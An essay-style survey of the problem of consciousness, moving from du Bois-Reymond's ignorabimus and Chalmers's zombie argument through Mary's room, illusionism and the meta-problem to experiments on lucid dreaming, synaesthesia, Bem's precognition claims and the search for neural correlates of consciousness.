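Pecere concludes that du Bois-Reymond was committed neither to materialism nor to any rival theory. Du Bois-Reymond thought nobody knew what matter is, so he would not have learned much by calling the mind material. He thought the simplest hypothesis was that anyone who understood the nature of matter would also understand how it can feel. This is close to Russellian monism, but he considered it pointless to pursue. He rejected Haeckel and Nägeli's view that atoms have sensations. He argued that even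 if every atom had a mind, we would not understand how a person comes to have a single one. This is the combination problem, which William James described eighteen years later.

The philosopher Friedrich Lange defended the lecture in the second edition of his *History of Materialism* with a thought experiment about two worlds that have the same history and whose inhabitants make the same gestures and sounds. In our world people feel and think, while in the other they are automata whose nerves carry sound to the brain although nobody hears anything. Lange argued that the scientist's formula for the two worlds would be identical. Leibniz had similarly written in the 1670s that if minds disappeared and the laws of nature stayed, human machines would go on writing and reading books without understanding them, although he added that this could not really happen.

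Philosophers now call the inhabitants of Lange's second world zombies, creatures physically just like us that have no experience. Du Bois-Reymond believed that copying Caesar's atoms would also copy his experience, so the copy would not be a zombie. Lange showed at most that we cannot tell from the formula which of the two worlds is ours. The modern argument against physicalism depends on the further claim that a world of zombies is really possible.

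### The seven riddles

In 1880 du Bois-Reymond gave another lecture, in which he listed seven "world riddles" and judged which of them science could solve.

| Riddle | His verdict in 1880 | Where it stands in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What matter and force are | Unsolvable | Physicists describe matter with quantum fields. Philosophers dispute whether anything underlies the structure they describe. |
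| Where motion came from | Unsolvable | Cosmologists trace it to a hot, dense early universe, but do not know why the universe was in that state. |
| How life began | Solvable | Unsolved. Chemists have made many of life's building blocks from simple substances but know no complete route to a living cell. |
| Why living things seem designed | Solvable | Natural selection and genetics explain this in outline. |
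| How simple sensation arises | Unsolvable | Unsolved. No explanation has general acceptance. |
| Rational thought and the origin of language | Solvable | Machines reason and converse. Scientists partly understand how brains do so, and do not know how language began. |
| Whether the will is free | Undecided | Philosophers still disagree, partly about what freedom would require. |

Scientists have answered or made progress on each riddle he called solvable, and nobody has answered the three he called unsolvable, which is a much better record than Comte's. But the questions about matter and motion ask for an explanation of whatever physicists start from, and every physical theory has to start from something it doesn't explain. Those questions might never be answered, and we would still learn nothing from that about pain, which, as Levine pointed out, occurs only in highly organised systems.

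His reasons for the verdict on matter have not held up well either. He argued in 1872 that atoms must either take up space, and so always be divisible, or be mere points of force, which he thought absurd. Physicists avoided the dilemma by adopting a different concept of matter, though they did not discover its inner nature. The contradiction he had thought permanent came from the concepts of his own time, and his concept of a brain process may have been just as temporary.

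Du Bois-Reymond also became more optimistic about part of the mind. In 1872 he argued that astronomical knowledge of the brain would not make even memory or habit intelligible. By 1880 he held that rational thought was not an unanswerable riddle if one took sensation for granted.

### Zombies and the argument from structure

Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, gives an argument that Pecere considers logically identical to du Bois-Reymond's:

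1. Physical descriptions tell us only about structure and dynamics, that is, how things are arranged and how they change.
2. From truths about structure and dynamics, one can deduce only more truths about structure and dynamics.
3. Truths about experience are not truths about structure and dynamics.
4. So nobody can deduce truths about experience from a physical description.

Chalmers's argument does not depend on atoms or the conservation of energy, so physicists cannot refute it just by discovering new particles or forces. "Structure" here includes function, because what a thing does consists of how it changes and what changes it causes.

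The claim that structure yields only structure needs a careful definition of "structure". Chalmers counts truths about space as structural, but he has also proposed defining spatial terms by the experiences that spatial things cause. Distance would then be whatever normally produces the experience of distance. Stoljar and Ebbers object that a statement about distance would already imply something about experience, which would make the claim trivially false. *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space* (2018) argues that Chalmers can keep both ideas. Even if Stoljar and Ebbers are right, they have found a fault in a definition, and nobody could use that fault to explain why C-fibre firing hurts.

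Chalmers's conclusion so far concerns only what people can deduce. He then uses zombies to argue that experience is not physical. If no physical description rules out a zombie world, we can conceive of one without contradiction. Chalmers infers that such a world is possible. It would be impossible if the physical facts were enough for experience, so he concludes that physicalism is false.

Pecere thinks du Bois-Reymond would have accepted all the premises of Chalmers's case against materialism but declined to take sides. That cannot be quite right, because the premises imply that materialism is false, and du Bois-Reymond left that question open. To be consistent, he would have had to reject the inference that whatever we cannot deduce from physical facts is not physical.

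The inference is open to doubt. A student who has not seen Euclid's proof may think they can conceive of a largest prime number, although there cannot be one. Chalmers answers that only what an ideal reasoner could conceive counts, and such a reasoner would notice the contradiction. But none of us is an ideal reasoner, so we cannot be certain that zombies would pass this test.

We can seem to imagine water that is not H₂O, although most philosophers think that water could not have been anything else. The philosopher Saul Kripke explained this in the 1970s by saying that we are really imagining some other liquid that looks like water. He argued that the same explanation fails for pain, because anything that feels like pain *is* pain. A physicalist therefore needs another explanation of why we can imagine C-fibres firing without pain.

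Many physicalists try to explain why zombies seem possible by appealing to the concepts we use. The philosopher Brian Loar developed this reply in 1990. It relies on *phenomenal concepts*, which people acquire by having an experience. On some versions, a person who thinks about pain in this way uses an actual or remembered pain to represent it, much as we put a word in quotation marks to refer to that word. The concept of C-fibre firing, by contrast, comes from anatomy, and a person who has never been in pain could learn it. Even if both concepts refer to the same event, we could not derive one description from the other by reasoning alone, so zombies would still seem possible.

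Chalmers responds with a dilemma about whether we can conceive of creatures physically just like us that lack these special concepts. If we can, physics doesn't explain the concepts, and the gap now lies between physics and the concepts. If we cannot, zombies have the concepts too. But zombies feel no pain and so don't know what it feels like, and Chalmers concludes that the concepts do not explain how we know this. A physicalist can answer that our knowledge of pain seems to go beyond anything a zombie could have only if one already assumes that experience is something beyond the physical.

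The physicalist is right that if phenomenal concepts work as Loar thought, we would fail to deduce pain from neuroscience even if pain were physical, so the failure would be poor evidence that pain is not physical. But this reply explains why we should not expect to see why C-fibre firing hurts, without helping anyone see it, and du Bois-Reymond could have accepted that.

### Mary and the blind neuroscientist

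Frank Jackson published the knowledge argument in 1982. It concerns Mary, an imaginary scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical.

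Philip Goff relies on this argument too. According to the *Times Higher Education* review of *Galileo's Error*, Goff was once an eliminative materialist, someone who thinks that feelings and thoughts belong to a primitive theory that science will replace. In February 2026 Walter Veit, a philosopher at the University of Reading, published a reply to Goff, and the two argued in the comments for five days. Veit presents the exchange in *My Debate With Philip Goff* (2026) and does not think either of them won.

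Goff began by rejecting two claims that he thought Veit had wrongly attributed to him. He does not believe that people's judgements about their own experience are infallible, or that we know from the inside what experience is in every creature. He then suggested that a neuroscientist blind from birth could surely never learn from science what it is like to see red. Veit replied that she would be much less clueless than a blind person who had read nothing on the subject, and that bat researchers such as Donald Griffin understand what it is like to be a bat better than most of us do. Goff agreed that she could learn a lot about the structure of colour experience, such as which colours resemble each other, but asked whether she would know how red looks.

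Veit also put a dilemma to Goff. Either science does not really explain even things that lack consciousness, or it sometimes explains what things fundamentally are. Goff can accept the first option, because he thinks physics describes only what matter does. But then the blind neuroscientist's ignorance is less distinctive than it seemed, since a chemist would be equally ignorant of the inner nature of water.

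Another reader suggested finding and curing the cause of the neuroscientist's blindness, so that she would see red for herself. That might work, but, as Goff had said, she would then learn how red looks by seeing it and not from the science. Veit's own explanation is that pain feels bad because such experiences helped animals to survive. As one commenter objected, this explains where the feeling came from but assumes there is a feeling for natural selection to favour.

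Dennett's response to Mary is more radical, because he denies that she learns anything. In his version, her captors try to trick her by showing her a blue banana as her first coloured object. Mary is not fooled, because she knows every effect that blue and yellow light would have on her, including the thoughts each would produce, and so recognises the colour from her own reactions. This is a useful warning that we can hardly imagine knowing *all* the physical facts. However, Mary works out the colour only after looking at the banana, and Dennett has not shown that she knew beforehand how it would look.

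The philosophers Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis accept that Mary gains something, but think it is an ability. Someone can know all the physics of cycling and still be unable to ride a bicycle. Similarly, they argue, Mary becomes able to imagine, remember and recognise red without learning any new fact. But people can tell apart many more shades side by side than they can recognise later. While Mary looks at one exact shade, she knows what it is like, but a minute later she may be unable to pick it out or picture it. So it is doubtful that her knowledge consists only of these abilities.

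The account of phenomenal concepts avoids this problem. Mary had read scientific descriptions of the experience of red, and now she can think about the same experience in a new way. She has learned something true, so she would naturally say that she has learned a fact, but it may be a fact about the brain that she already knew. Jackson himself later gave up the knowledge argument. One of his reasons was that Mary's astonished words on leaving the room have physical causes, so a nonphysical quality of red would do nothing to produce them.

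Mary's case does show that a person cannot acquire every concept by reading. This limits what science can convey, but conveying an experience is different from explaining it. A geologist can explain an earthquake to people who have never felt the ground shake. But a full explanation of red would also have to make clear why it looks the way it does and not like green, and Mary could not work this out in her room. Du Bois-Reymond held that such an explanation was impossible, while Goff writes in *The Problem with Materialism and the Explanatory Power of Panpsychism* (Conscience and Consciousness, 2018) that he would not want to stop materialists from trying to give one, and that success would be remarkable.

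### Is the human mind closed to the answer?

The British biologist T. H. Huxley wrote in 1866 that consciousness appearing when something irritates nervous tissue is as unaccountable as the Djinn appearing when Aladdin rubs his lamp. Two years later the physicist John Tyndall suggested that people can't explain it because they lack "the intellectual organ" needed to reason from the physics of the brain to the facts of consciousness, though he allowed that evolution might one day supply it.

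McGinn's cognitive closure descends from this idea, and he cites Huxley as a predecessor. Pecere therefore objects to philosophers who treat McGinn and du Bois-Reymond as holding the same view. McGinn puts the limit in human minds, whereas du Bois-Reymond thought that even an intellect that could follow every atom in the universe and calculate without error would understand sensation no better than we do.

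McGinn's argument has these premises:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains experience.
2. Introspection acquaints us with experience but not with the brain, and the senses show us the brain only as an object in space.
3. When we introduce a concept to explain what we perceive in space, it is a concept of the same general kind.
4. Nothing of that kind could explain experience.

We can therefore never grasp the property that does explain it. The idea that concepts drawn from perception lead only to more such concepts closely resembles Chalmers's claim that structure yields only structure and du Bois-Reymond's claim that motion yields only motion.

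But theoretical concepts can be very unlike what we perceive. The wave function that Heitler and London used for the two electrons in a hydrogen molecule depends on six position coordinates, three for each electron, so it is not an object in ordinary space. McGinn can answer that physicists introduced it to explain things they could observe, such as spectra. But people who study pain have their subjects' reports and their own pains as well as measurements of the brain, and they need a theory of how all these are related. McGinn does not show that a concept introduced for that purpose would have to be of something spatial.

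His comparison with animals also has a weakness, which Dennett pointed out in replying to similar claims. A monkey can neither understand electrons nor wonder about them. People understand the question of why pain hurts well enough to argue about it and reject bad answers, though this does not guarantee that they can find a good one. The armadillo's ignorance of arithmetic is therefore a poor model for our ignorance about experience. We would also expect the long failure to explain experience if the problem were merely very difficult.

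### Can science study what only one person feels?

Love claims that the problem of experience is not a scientific problem. Science is inherently third-personal, because any observer, even an alien, could in principle reproduce its findings, whereas experience consists in how things are for one subject and so is inherently first-personal. Love argues that scientific findings cannot be translated into first-personal terms, so expecting science to explain experience is a category error, like expecting it to discover the meaning of life. As a test, he proposes replacing "consciousness" with "the Meaning of Life" in a claim about consciousness. If the result is obviously absurd, the original claim may have been absurd too.

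The test is unreliable, because "aspirin relieves pain" is a good scientific claim while "aspirin relieves the meaning of life" is nonsense. Doctors ask patients to report how they feel after taking aspirin because the reports are evidence about the pain, even though Love might say that clinical trials establish only what patients report.

John Searle distinguished two senses in which something can be subjective. A pain exists only while someone feels it, but whether a particular person is in pain is a matter of fact, which other people can investigate and get wrong. Love's description of science concerns how researchers check their claims, and does not imply that those claims cannot be about experience. Why Evolution Is True's *Panpsychism an interview and a critique* (2020) credits Patricia Churchland with the related point that researchers need not have an experience themselves to study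 how it arises.

Du Bois-Reymond knew of good examples, and he praised the German physicist Gustav Fechner's early attempts to measure sensation. Ernst Weber had found that the smallest difference people notice between two weights is a roughly constant fraction of the weight. If someone can just notice 2 grams added to 100, that person will need about 4 grams added to 200. From this Fechner derived a law:

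S = k log(I / I₀)

S is the strength of the sensation, I is the strength of the stimulus, I₀ is the weakest stimulus the person can detect, and k is a constant that depends on the sense. Any laboratory can repeat the measurements, even though they concern how heavy things feel. But to derive his law, Fechner had to assume that every just noticeable difference is an equal step in sensation, which comparing weights cannot test. In the 1950s the psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to assign numbers to their sensations, and found that the numbers rose as a power of the stimulus. Psychologists could criticise both methods and compare the results, as scientists do with other quantities they cannot observe directly.

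Love does not object to research of this kind, or to studies of how experience breaks down under anaesthesia. He compares such work to a survey of what people find meaningful, which measures their opinions and not the meaning of life. The comparison seems unfair to people in pain, who usually report the pain itself and not an opinion about something else.

Love's argument is stronger for creatures and machines that cannot give reports we trust. Even in humans, he points out, no biological marker can prove or disprove that a person is in pain. Researchers still judge the markers against what patients say, but a fish can give no such report. Love concludes that science can neither establish nor deny experience in such cases, and that we have to rely on other things, such as analogy, behaviour and evolutionary kinship. But these look like scientific evidence, though weak. Realists infer electrons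 from their effects. A biologist reasons in a similar way when inferring pain in a fish from its damage receptors, its stress hormones and its avoidance of the place where it was hurt, but has much less to check the conclusion against.

Love's remaining claim, that no translation is possible, mostly restates the explanatory gap. He supports it with the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that mental events are physical events even though mental descriptions do not reduce to physical ones. If Davidson was right, the feeling of a burn could be an event in the brain even if Love is correct that no science will ever explain that feeling.

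## Unusual experiences and which reports science accepted

Doctors generally believe patients who say they are in pain, partly because almost everyone has been in pain. Stranger reports are harder to judge. Some people say that they know they are dreaming while they dream, that the letter A looks red to them, or that they have foreseen an accident. Scientists doubted all of these reports and eventually tested them. The reports about dreams and coloured letters turned out to describe something real, but the best tests of foreseeing the future have found no evidence that people can do it.

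### James and the white crow

In his 1890 essay "The Hidden Self", William James complained that scientists neglect observations that don't fit their theories. He called these observations the "unclassified residuum" and thought new discoveries were most likely to come from them. He was thinking largely of trances, apparitions and miraculous cures, which people had reported for centuries and academics had mostly ignored.

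In his *1896 Society for Psychical Research President's Address*, James said that a single white crow is enough to refute the law that all crows are black, and that his own white crow was the Boston medium Leonora Piper. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *William James*, which the same society publishes, he believed that Piper showed knowledge in her trances that she could not have gained in ordinary ways. He also warned that fixed beliefs about what is impossible distort science as much as fraud or wishful thinking does.

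His logic is sound, but a white crow refutes the law only if it is really white. With a medium, that means ruling out fraud, lucky guesses and the hints that clients give without noticing. James never found a case that satisfied most other scientists. In *Final Impressions Of A Psychical Researcher*, published the year before he died, he admitted that he had made no theoretical progress in 25 years. Still, he had urged scientists to investigate odd reports, and some who did found that the reports were true.

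### Signals from inside a dream

In a lucid dream, the dreamer knows they are dreaming. Aristotle mentioned such dreams, but many people in the twentieth century doubted that they occur. The philosopher Norman Malcolm argued in 1959 that a sleeping person cannot make judgements, so nobody could realise while asleep that they were dreaming. Some sleep researchers suspected that lucid dreamers wake for a few seconds and later mistake this for part of the dream. Asking dreamers in the morning could not settle the matter, because they might misremember.

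Researchers needed a signal from the dreamer during the dream. Vivid dreams are most common in REM sleep, when most of the body's muscles are paralysed but the eyes can still move. In England, Keith Hearne studied the lucid dreamer Alan Worsley, who decided to move his eyes left and right eight times whenever he became lucid. Susan Blackmore writes in *Lucid Dreaming: Awake in Your Sleep?* that Hearne found this signal in the middle of REM sleep. Stephen LaBerge at Stanford University, unaware of Hearne's work, tried the same experiment and also succeeded.

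*Lucid dreaming* (LaBerge, Levitan and Dement, 1986) describes a larger set of recordings from 13 volunteers who said they could have lucid dreams on demand. The volunteers slept in a laboratory while instruments recorded their brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone. On waking, they reported having signalled in 80 dreams. A judge who did not know when they had made these reports searched the recordings for each signal, and matched 76 of the 80 to a moment in the correct period of REM sleep. After signalling, the volunteers stayed in REM sleep for another 115 seconds on average, which is hard to reconcile with a brief awakening. Two volunteers supplied more than half of the 76 dreams, so the experiment provides little evidence about how common the ability is.

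In *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*, Konkoly, Appel and colleagues (2021) asked dreamers questions they could not have prepared for, because a sleeper who moves their eyes in a prearranged way might only be carrying out a habit. Four laboratories, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, tested 36 people. In one session, a 19-year-old American signalled that he was lucid, and an experimenter asked him aloud what 8 minus 6 was. Within three seconds he moved his eyes left and right twice. When he woke, he said he had been dreaming about a video game and remembered the problem.

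The experimenters tried to communicate with participants during REM sleep in 57 sessions, but participants signalled a lucid dream in only 15 of them. The experimenters asked 158 questions during those dreams, and raters who did not know the expected answers helped score the recordings. For comparison, the teams also questioned people in REM sleep who gave no sign of being lucid, either then or afterwards.

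| Response | Lucid dreams (158 questions) | Other REM sleep (379 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 29 | 1 |
| Wrong | 5 | 1 |
| Unclear | 28 | 11 |
| None | 96 | 366 |

One man with narcolepsy, a disorder that often brings on lucid dreams, gave 21 of the 29 correct answers. Five people doing arithmetic gave the other eight, along with three wrong answers. Each problem had at least four possible answers, so random signals should have produced about three wrong answers for every right one. The numbers are small, but together with the earlier eye signals they leave little doubt that some people can understand a question and answer it while dreaming.

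The recordings also revealed mistakes in what people said after waking. A German participant received the problem "4 minus 0" in flashes of light and correctly signalled 4, but later remembered the problem as "4 plus 0". Others forgot being asked anything. Lucid dreamers were right that they have lucid dreams, even though some misremembered what happened in them.

### Coloured letters

In people with synaesthesia, one kind of experience reliably brings on another. For some, each letter or number has its own colour, and for others spoken words do. Francis Galton collected accounts of this in the 1880s, but psychologists lost interest for much of the twentieth century. The reported colours might have been figures of speech, like calling a shirt "loud", or memories of a childhood alphabet book.

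Researchers can test such a report by asking for it again without warning. In 1993 Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues read a list of words to nine people who said that words evoked colours for them, and repeated the list a year later. About 92 per cent of the answers were the same. People without synaesthesia, asked to choose a colour for each word, gave the same answer 38 per cent of the time after only a week.

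Some people with synaesthesia report seeing colours when they look at black letters or numbers. One test checks whether they name the same colour for each symbol every time, but someone with an excellent memory might pass it without seeing any colours. In 2001 V. S. Ramachandran and Edward Hubbard tested perception instead. They briefly showed people a screen full of black symbols, some of which formed a hidden shape, such as a triangle of 2s among 5s. If the 2s look red and the 5s look green, the triangle should be easier to find. Two people with synaesthesia identified the shape about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for other people.

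In 2010 Jamie Ward and colleagues tested 36 people with synaesthesia and found a smaller advantage than earlier work had. Their participants usually saw colours on only some of the symbols, and the shapes did not stand out at once as they would in coloured ink. The colours seem to depend on attending to a symbol and recognising it.

The suspicion about childhood memories also turned out to be partly right. In 2013 Nathan Witthoft and Jonathan Winawer described eleven people whose letter colours closely matched a popular set of toy magnets. The magnets explain why A is red for these people, but not why they still see red thirty years later, when most people who played with them do not. Their reports of seeing colours can still be accurate even if the colours came from a toy.

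### Guessing the future

In *Feeling the Future* (2011), the Cornell psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments on whether future events can influence people in the present. More than a thousand people took part, and eight of the experiments gave statistically significant results. Bem used the ordinary methods of social psychology and published in a leading journal in the field, so his colleagues could not easily dismiss the results.

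In the first experiment, 100 students each guessed 36 times which of two curtains on a computer screen hid a picture. The computer chose the picture and its position only after each guess, so a student who did better than chance would apparently be responding to something that had not happened yet. The students were right 53.1 per cent of the time when the picture was erotic. For other pictures they were right 49.8 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce.

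Critics pointed out that luck could easily have produced such results. Bem had compared several kinds of picture. If a researcher tests for five independent effects, none of which exists, the chance that at least one will pass the usual 5 per cent significance test is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Bem wrote that his main hypothesis concerned the erotic pictures, but he had not registered it publicly beforehand, so nobody else could check. His smaller experiments also tended to show larger effects, as one would expect if he had sometimes stopped collecting data when the results looked good. *Failing the Future* (2012), by Stuart Ritchie, Richard Wiseman and Christopher French, mentions this criticism and reports three failed attempts to repeat another of Bem's experiments, in which students seemed to remember more of the words that they would practise only after the memory test.

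In *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) repeated the curtain experiment using a procedure agreed on by 15 experts who accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 who rejected it. The team decided in advance which analyses would count and when the study would stop. Experimenters had to submit a video of a practice session, the software sent every guess directly to a public archive, and outside auditors checked the work. In ten laboratories, 2,115 people made 37,836 guesses about erotic pictures and were right 49.89 per cent of the time.

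The difference between the two experiments is clearer when one knows how far luck is likely to move the score. The standard error, a measure of this, is:

SE = √(0.25 / n)

Here n is the number of guesses. Bem's students made 1,560 guesses about erotic pictures, which gives a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Their score was a little over two standard errors above chance. For 37,836 guesses the standard error is 0.26 points, and the new score was less than half a standard error below chance. If people could guess right 53.1 per cent of the time, the new score would have been about twelve standard errors too low.

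Any experiment can miss an effect that is small enough. Kekecs and colleagues calculated that their design would almost certainly detect a true rate of 51 per cent but would probably miss one of 50.2 per cent. In *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025) tested 26,483 people online. In their first study, participants scored 49.48 per cent on erotic pictures, slightly below chance. The researchers ran a second study of 127,000 guesses to check this unexpected result and got 49.65 per cent, which luck alone would produce about once in 77 such studies. In a third study, of 217,800 guesses, the score was 50.07 per cent, and Walleczek and colleagues concluded that the earlier result was more plausibly a false alarm. Without the third study, someone might have taken that result as evidence that people can sense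 the future and avoid it.

### Why some reports survived testing

Scientists accepted lucid dreaming and synaesthesia without a full explanation of either. They still don't know exactly how a dreaming brain becomes lucid, or why only some people see letters as coloured. Bem was therefore right that the lack of a theory is no reason to reject evidence for precognition, and that people have often discovered a phenomenon long before explaining it.

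Acceptance depended more on whether researchers could find a test that would come out differently if the sceptics were right. If lucid dreamers were only waking briefly, their signals should have appeared during wakefulness, but they appeared in REM sleep. If synaesthesia were a figure of speech, people should have changed their answers over a year, but they mostly gave the same ones. Sceptics about precognition expected Bem's effect to vanish once researchers could no longer choose their analyses after seeing the data or stop collecting data when they liked, and it did.

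The strangeness of precognition is still a reason to demand more evidence for it. It would require an event to influence something that happened earlier, and nothing in known physics suggests how a picture on a screen could do that. Lucid dreaming only requires a sleeping brain to do something that waking brains already do. But the case against Bem's result doesn't depend on the strangeness of precognition, since about 400,000 later guesses about erotic pictures give no reason to think the effect exists.

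Bem's students also differed from the lucid dreamers in that they made guesses, not claims. Many other people do report vivid premonitions. Failed guessing experiments do not show that these people are lying about how the premonitions felt, because the experiments test only whether such feelings carry information about the future.

### Explaining a report without believing it

Anyone who takes all phenomena seriously has to explain why people report premonitions, but can do so without believing that anyone foresees the future. Suppose each person has a vivid dream that happens to match the next day's events once in 10,000 nights. In a city of a million people, about a hundred will have such a dream every night. They will remember it and tell their friends, while the rest forget dreams that came to nothing. This explains why honest people report premonitions.

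Sometimes investigators reject one part of a report and keep another. In the 1780s many people in Paris said that a magnetic fluid described by the physician Franz Mesmer had cured them. In 1784 a French royal commission that included Benjamin Franklin studied patients of Mesmer's follower Charles d'Eslon. The commissioners found that patients had convulsions when they wrongly believed that someone was magnetising them, and felt nothing when someone did it without their knowledge. They concluded that the fluid did not exist, and that the convulsions were real but caused by imagination. A century later doctors were studying similar effects as hypnosis.

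Daniel Dennett made this attitude into a general method for studying the mind, which he called heterophenomenology. The researcher records what a person says and does, and treats their sincere statements as an account of how the world seems to them. At this stage the researcher does not decide whether the account is true, just as an anthropologist can describe a tribe's forest god in detail without believing in it. The researcher then tries to explain why the person believes what they say, and the explanation might be that it is true.

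Dennett had good reasons for caution. Most people believe that they see colour and detail across their whole field of vision. He asks them to look straight ahead while someone slowly moves a playing card from the edge of their view towards the centre. They usually cannot tell whether the card is red or black until it is surprisingly close to the centre. People can therefore be wrong about their current experience as well as about last night's dream.

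Chalmers does not object to collecting reports, but he thinks heterophenomenology leaves out the most important data. In his view, the first-person data of someone in pain include the pain itself, not just the belief that they are in pain. He accuses Dennett of "third-person absolutism", by which he means that Dennett looks at himself from the outside and then finds only reactions and abilities to explain. When Dennett asked what independent evidence there is for experience, Chalmers replied that we have no independent evidence for space and time either, because all the evidence for them already concerns where and when things happen. Similarly, he said, the evidence for experience consists of experience.

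Dennett answers this appeal to first-person data with a dilemma. If people have experiences they do not believe they have, those experiences are as hidden from them as from everyone else, so they are useless as data. If people believe in experiences they do not have, only the belief needs explaining. Either way, he argues, a scientist loses nothing by starting from beliefs.

The dilemma omits the ordinary case, in which someone believes they are in pain and is right. A complete explanation of the belief might still leave the pain unexplained. So Dennett's method is a good way to collect evidence, but it does not establish that beliefs about experience are all that a science of the mind has to explain. Researchers on both sides could use the method and run the same experiments. Of the 96 questions that lucid dreamers did not answer, some may have gone unheard, and others may have been heard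 and forgotten. Both Dennett and Chalmers would want better signals to tell these apart, and both could use brain measures of consciousness if researchers find reliable ones.

### Could experience be an illusion?

Illusionists think that people's beliefs about experience are systematically mistaken. The philosopher Keith Frankish, who did most to establish the name in 2016, accepts that people see colours and suffer pain in the sense that they are in states with the usual causes and effects. He denies that these states have the felt qualities that Chalmers thinks nobody could deduce from physics. He thinks our brains give us a simplified and misleading picture of our own states when we introspect, and he compares this to a visual illusion. In the Müller-Lyer drawing, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after we have measured them. Likewise, someone convinced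 by illusionism would still find it natural to think that pain has a felt quality.

Galen Strawson considers the claim that conscious experience is an illusion the silliest anyone has ever made. He argues that an illusion of experience would itself be an experience. People can be wrong about the lengths of two lines because a line's actual length can differ from how long it looks. Strawson argues that pain allows no such difference. If it seems to someone that they are in agony, then they are in agony, because seeming to hurt in that way already hurts.

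Illusionists reply that "seems" has two meanings. It can refer to a felt appearance or to an inclination to believe something, as when it seems to an accountant that the figures don't add up. Such an inclination need not feel like anything in particular. When illusionists say that pain seems to have a felt quality, they mean that the brain represents it as having one and that the person is inclined to believe it does. A representation need not have the quality it represents, just as the word "red" can be printed in black ink. Strawson's objection succeeds only if every seeming is a felt appearance, which illusionists deny.

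This reply shows that illusionism doesn't contradict itself, but the view is still hard to believe. A person with a burnt hand seems to have more than an inclination to believe something. And people discovered the Müller-Lyer illusion by measuring the lines, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether pain has a felt quality. Illusionists instead look for support in an explanation of why a brain would produce the belief that pain has a felt quality if that belief were false.

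### Why people say there is a hard problem

In a 2018 paper, Chalmers called this task the meta-problem of consciousness. The task is to explain why people think there is a hard problem, and why they say that no account of the brain could capture what red looks like. He counts it among the easy problems because saying things is behaviour.

A partial explanation might start with a creature that picks ripe fruit and so has to tell red from green. Its visual system does this through elaborate comparisons of signals from the eye, but the part of its brain that controls speech doesn't need the details and receives only the result. If asked how it knows the fruit is red, the creature can say only that it looks red. It can't break redness down further because it has no access to anything simpler, so it may conclude that redness is a simple quality that no mechanism could explain. The neuroscientist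 Michael Graziano has proposed something similar for attention. He thinks the brain keeps a rough model of its own attention that omits the nerve cells, and that people who rely on this model describe their awareness as something ghostly.

Nobody has yet confirmed a complete explanation of why people would believe in felt qualities whether or not they existed. If someone did, illusionists would argue that this belief is no longer evidence for felt qualities, just as belief in premonitions is not evidence for premonitions once coincidence and selective memory explain it.

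The strength of this argument depends on what experience is. If pain is a brain process, as many physicalists hold, it presumably helps cause people's reports of pain. An explanation of the reports would then include the pain, described in neural terms, and so would not undermine belief in it. The argument is a bigger problem for Chalmers. Because he accepts causal closure, his laws give pain no part in producing the words "that hurt", and it is already a strange coincidence that the words are true. A successful theory of the meta-problem would make the coincidence look even stranger.

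It would not prove illusionism, however, because a dualist who accepts causal closure, a physicalist and an illusionist could all accept the same account of how the brain produces the reports and still disagree about whether the reports are true. Researchers testing precognition could compare the guesses with the pictures that appeared afterwards, but they can compare a report of pain with the pain only through the person having it.

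### Is the concept at fault?

People might instead be having experiences but classifying them badly. In *What if 'consciousness' isn't real?* (2026), the philosopher Tim Bayne argues that "consciousness" may not belong in the language of science. A good scientific concept groups things that share an underlying nature. The concept of consciousness might group things that have little in common, or separate things that belong together, which could be one reason researchers have struggled for decades to agree on which animals and machines are conscious.

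Bayne points out that the concept is less universal than English speakers might expect. In 1988 the Oxford philosopher Kathleen Wilkes argued that ancient Greek, Mandarin, Croatian and English before the seventeenth century have no equivalent. In Mapudungun, an Indigenous language of Chile, the nearest word is *rakizuam*, which also covers awareness of depending on other people and nature. If Mapudungun had become the language of science, researchers might be asking different questions about other minds.

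He concedes that the missing words prove nothing, since those languages had no word for quarks either. The observation is still relevant to the meta-problem. If every human brain misrepresents experience in the same way, we would expect people everywhere to have found experience puzzling in much the same way. If they haven't, the hard problem may come partly from European philosophy as well as from the brain. But people can notice things for which their language has no single word. To find out whether they share the puzzle, researchers would have to ask them about particular cases, such as whether someone who has never seen colours could know what red looks like.

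A faulty concept would be a smaller error than the one illusionists propose. In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour found that the name "jade" covered two different minerals. Geologists now study the two separately, but jade bracelets still exist. If researchers replaced "consciousness" with several better concepts, they might drop the question of whether bees are conscious and ask more precise ones. Someone who had just burnt a hand could still ask why it hurts, because that question is about a particular pain and doesn't use the word "consciousness".

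## The search for the brain basis of consciousness since 1990

The earlier cases bear on conscious experience mainly by analogy. Since 1990, however, neuroscientists have looked directly for the basis of consciousness in the brain, without first agreeing on a concept of it. Their record is evidence of how far such research can get.

In 1990 Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch published a paper complaining that most brain scientists never mentioned consciousness. Seth, He and Hohwy, in *Editorial* (2015), call the paper the rebirth of the field. Crick and Koch proposed to look first for the neural correlates of consciousness and ask later why experience accompanies them. Their candidate was groups of brain cells firing in step about 40 times a second.

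### Neurons that follow what someone sees

Researchers usually define a neural correlate as the smallest set of brain events that is enough for a particular experience. A heartbeat is not part of the correlate of seeing a face, even though nobody can see a face without one. Neither is the brain activity that moves the lips when someone reports seeing the face.

Binocular rivalry helps narrow the search. If one eye receives a picture of a face and the other a picture of a house, people see the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again, rather than a blend. The pictures never change, so if a neuron's firing changes with these switches, it reflects the experience and not just the light. In the 1990s Nikos Logothetis and colleagues trained monkeys to report with levers which picture they saw. Only about a fifth of the neurons they tested in the earliest visual areas changed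 their firing with the reports, compared with about nine in ten in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. According to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023), Crick was so excited by Logothetis's work that he predicted the correlates would be found by the end of the century.

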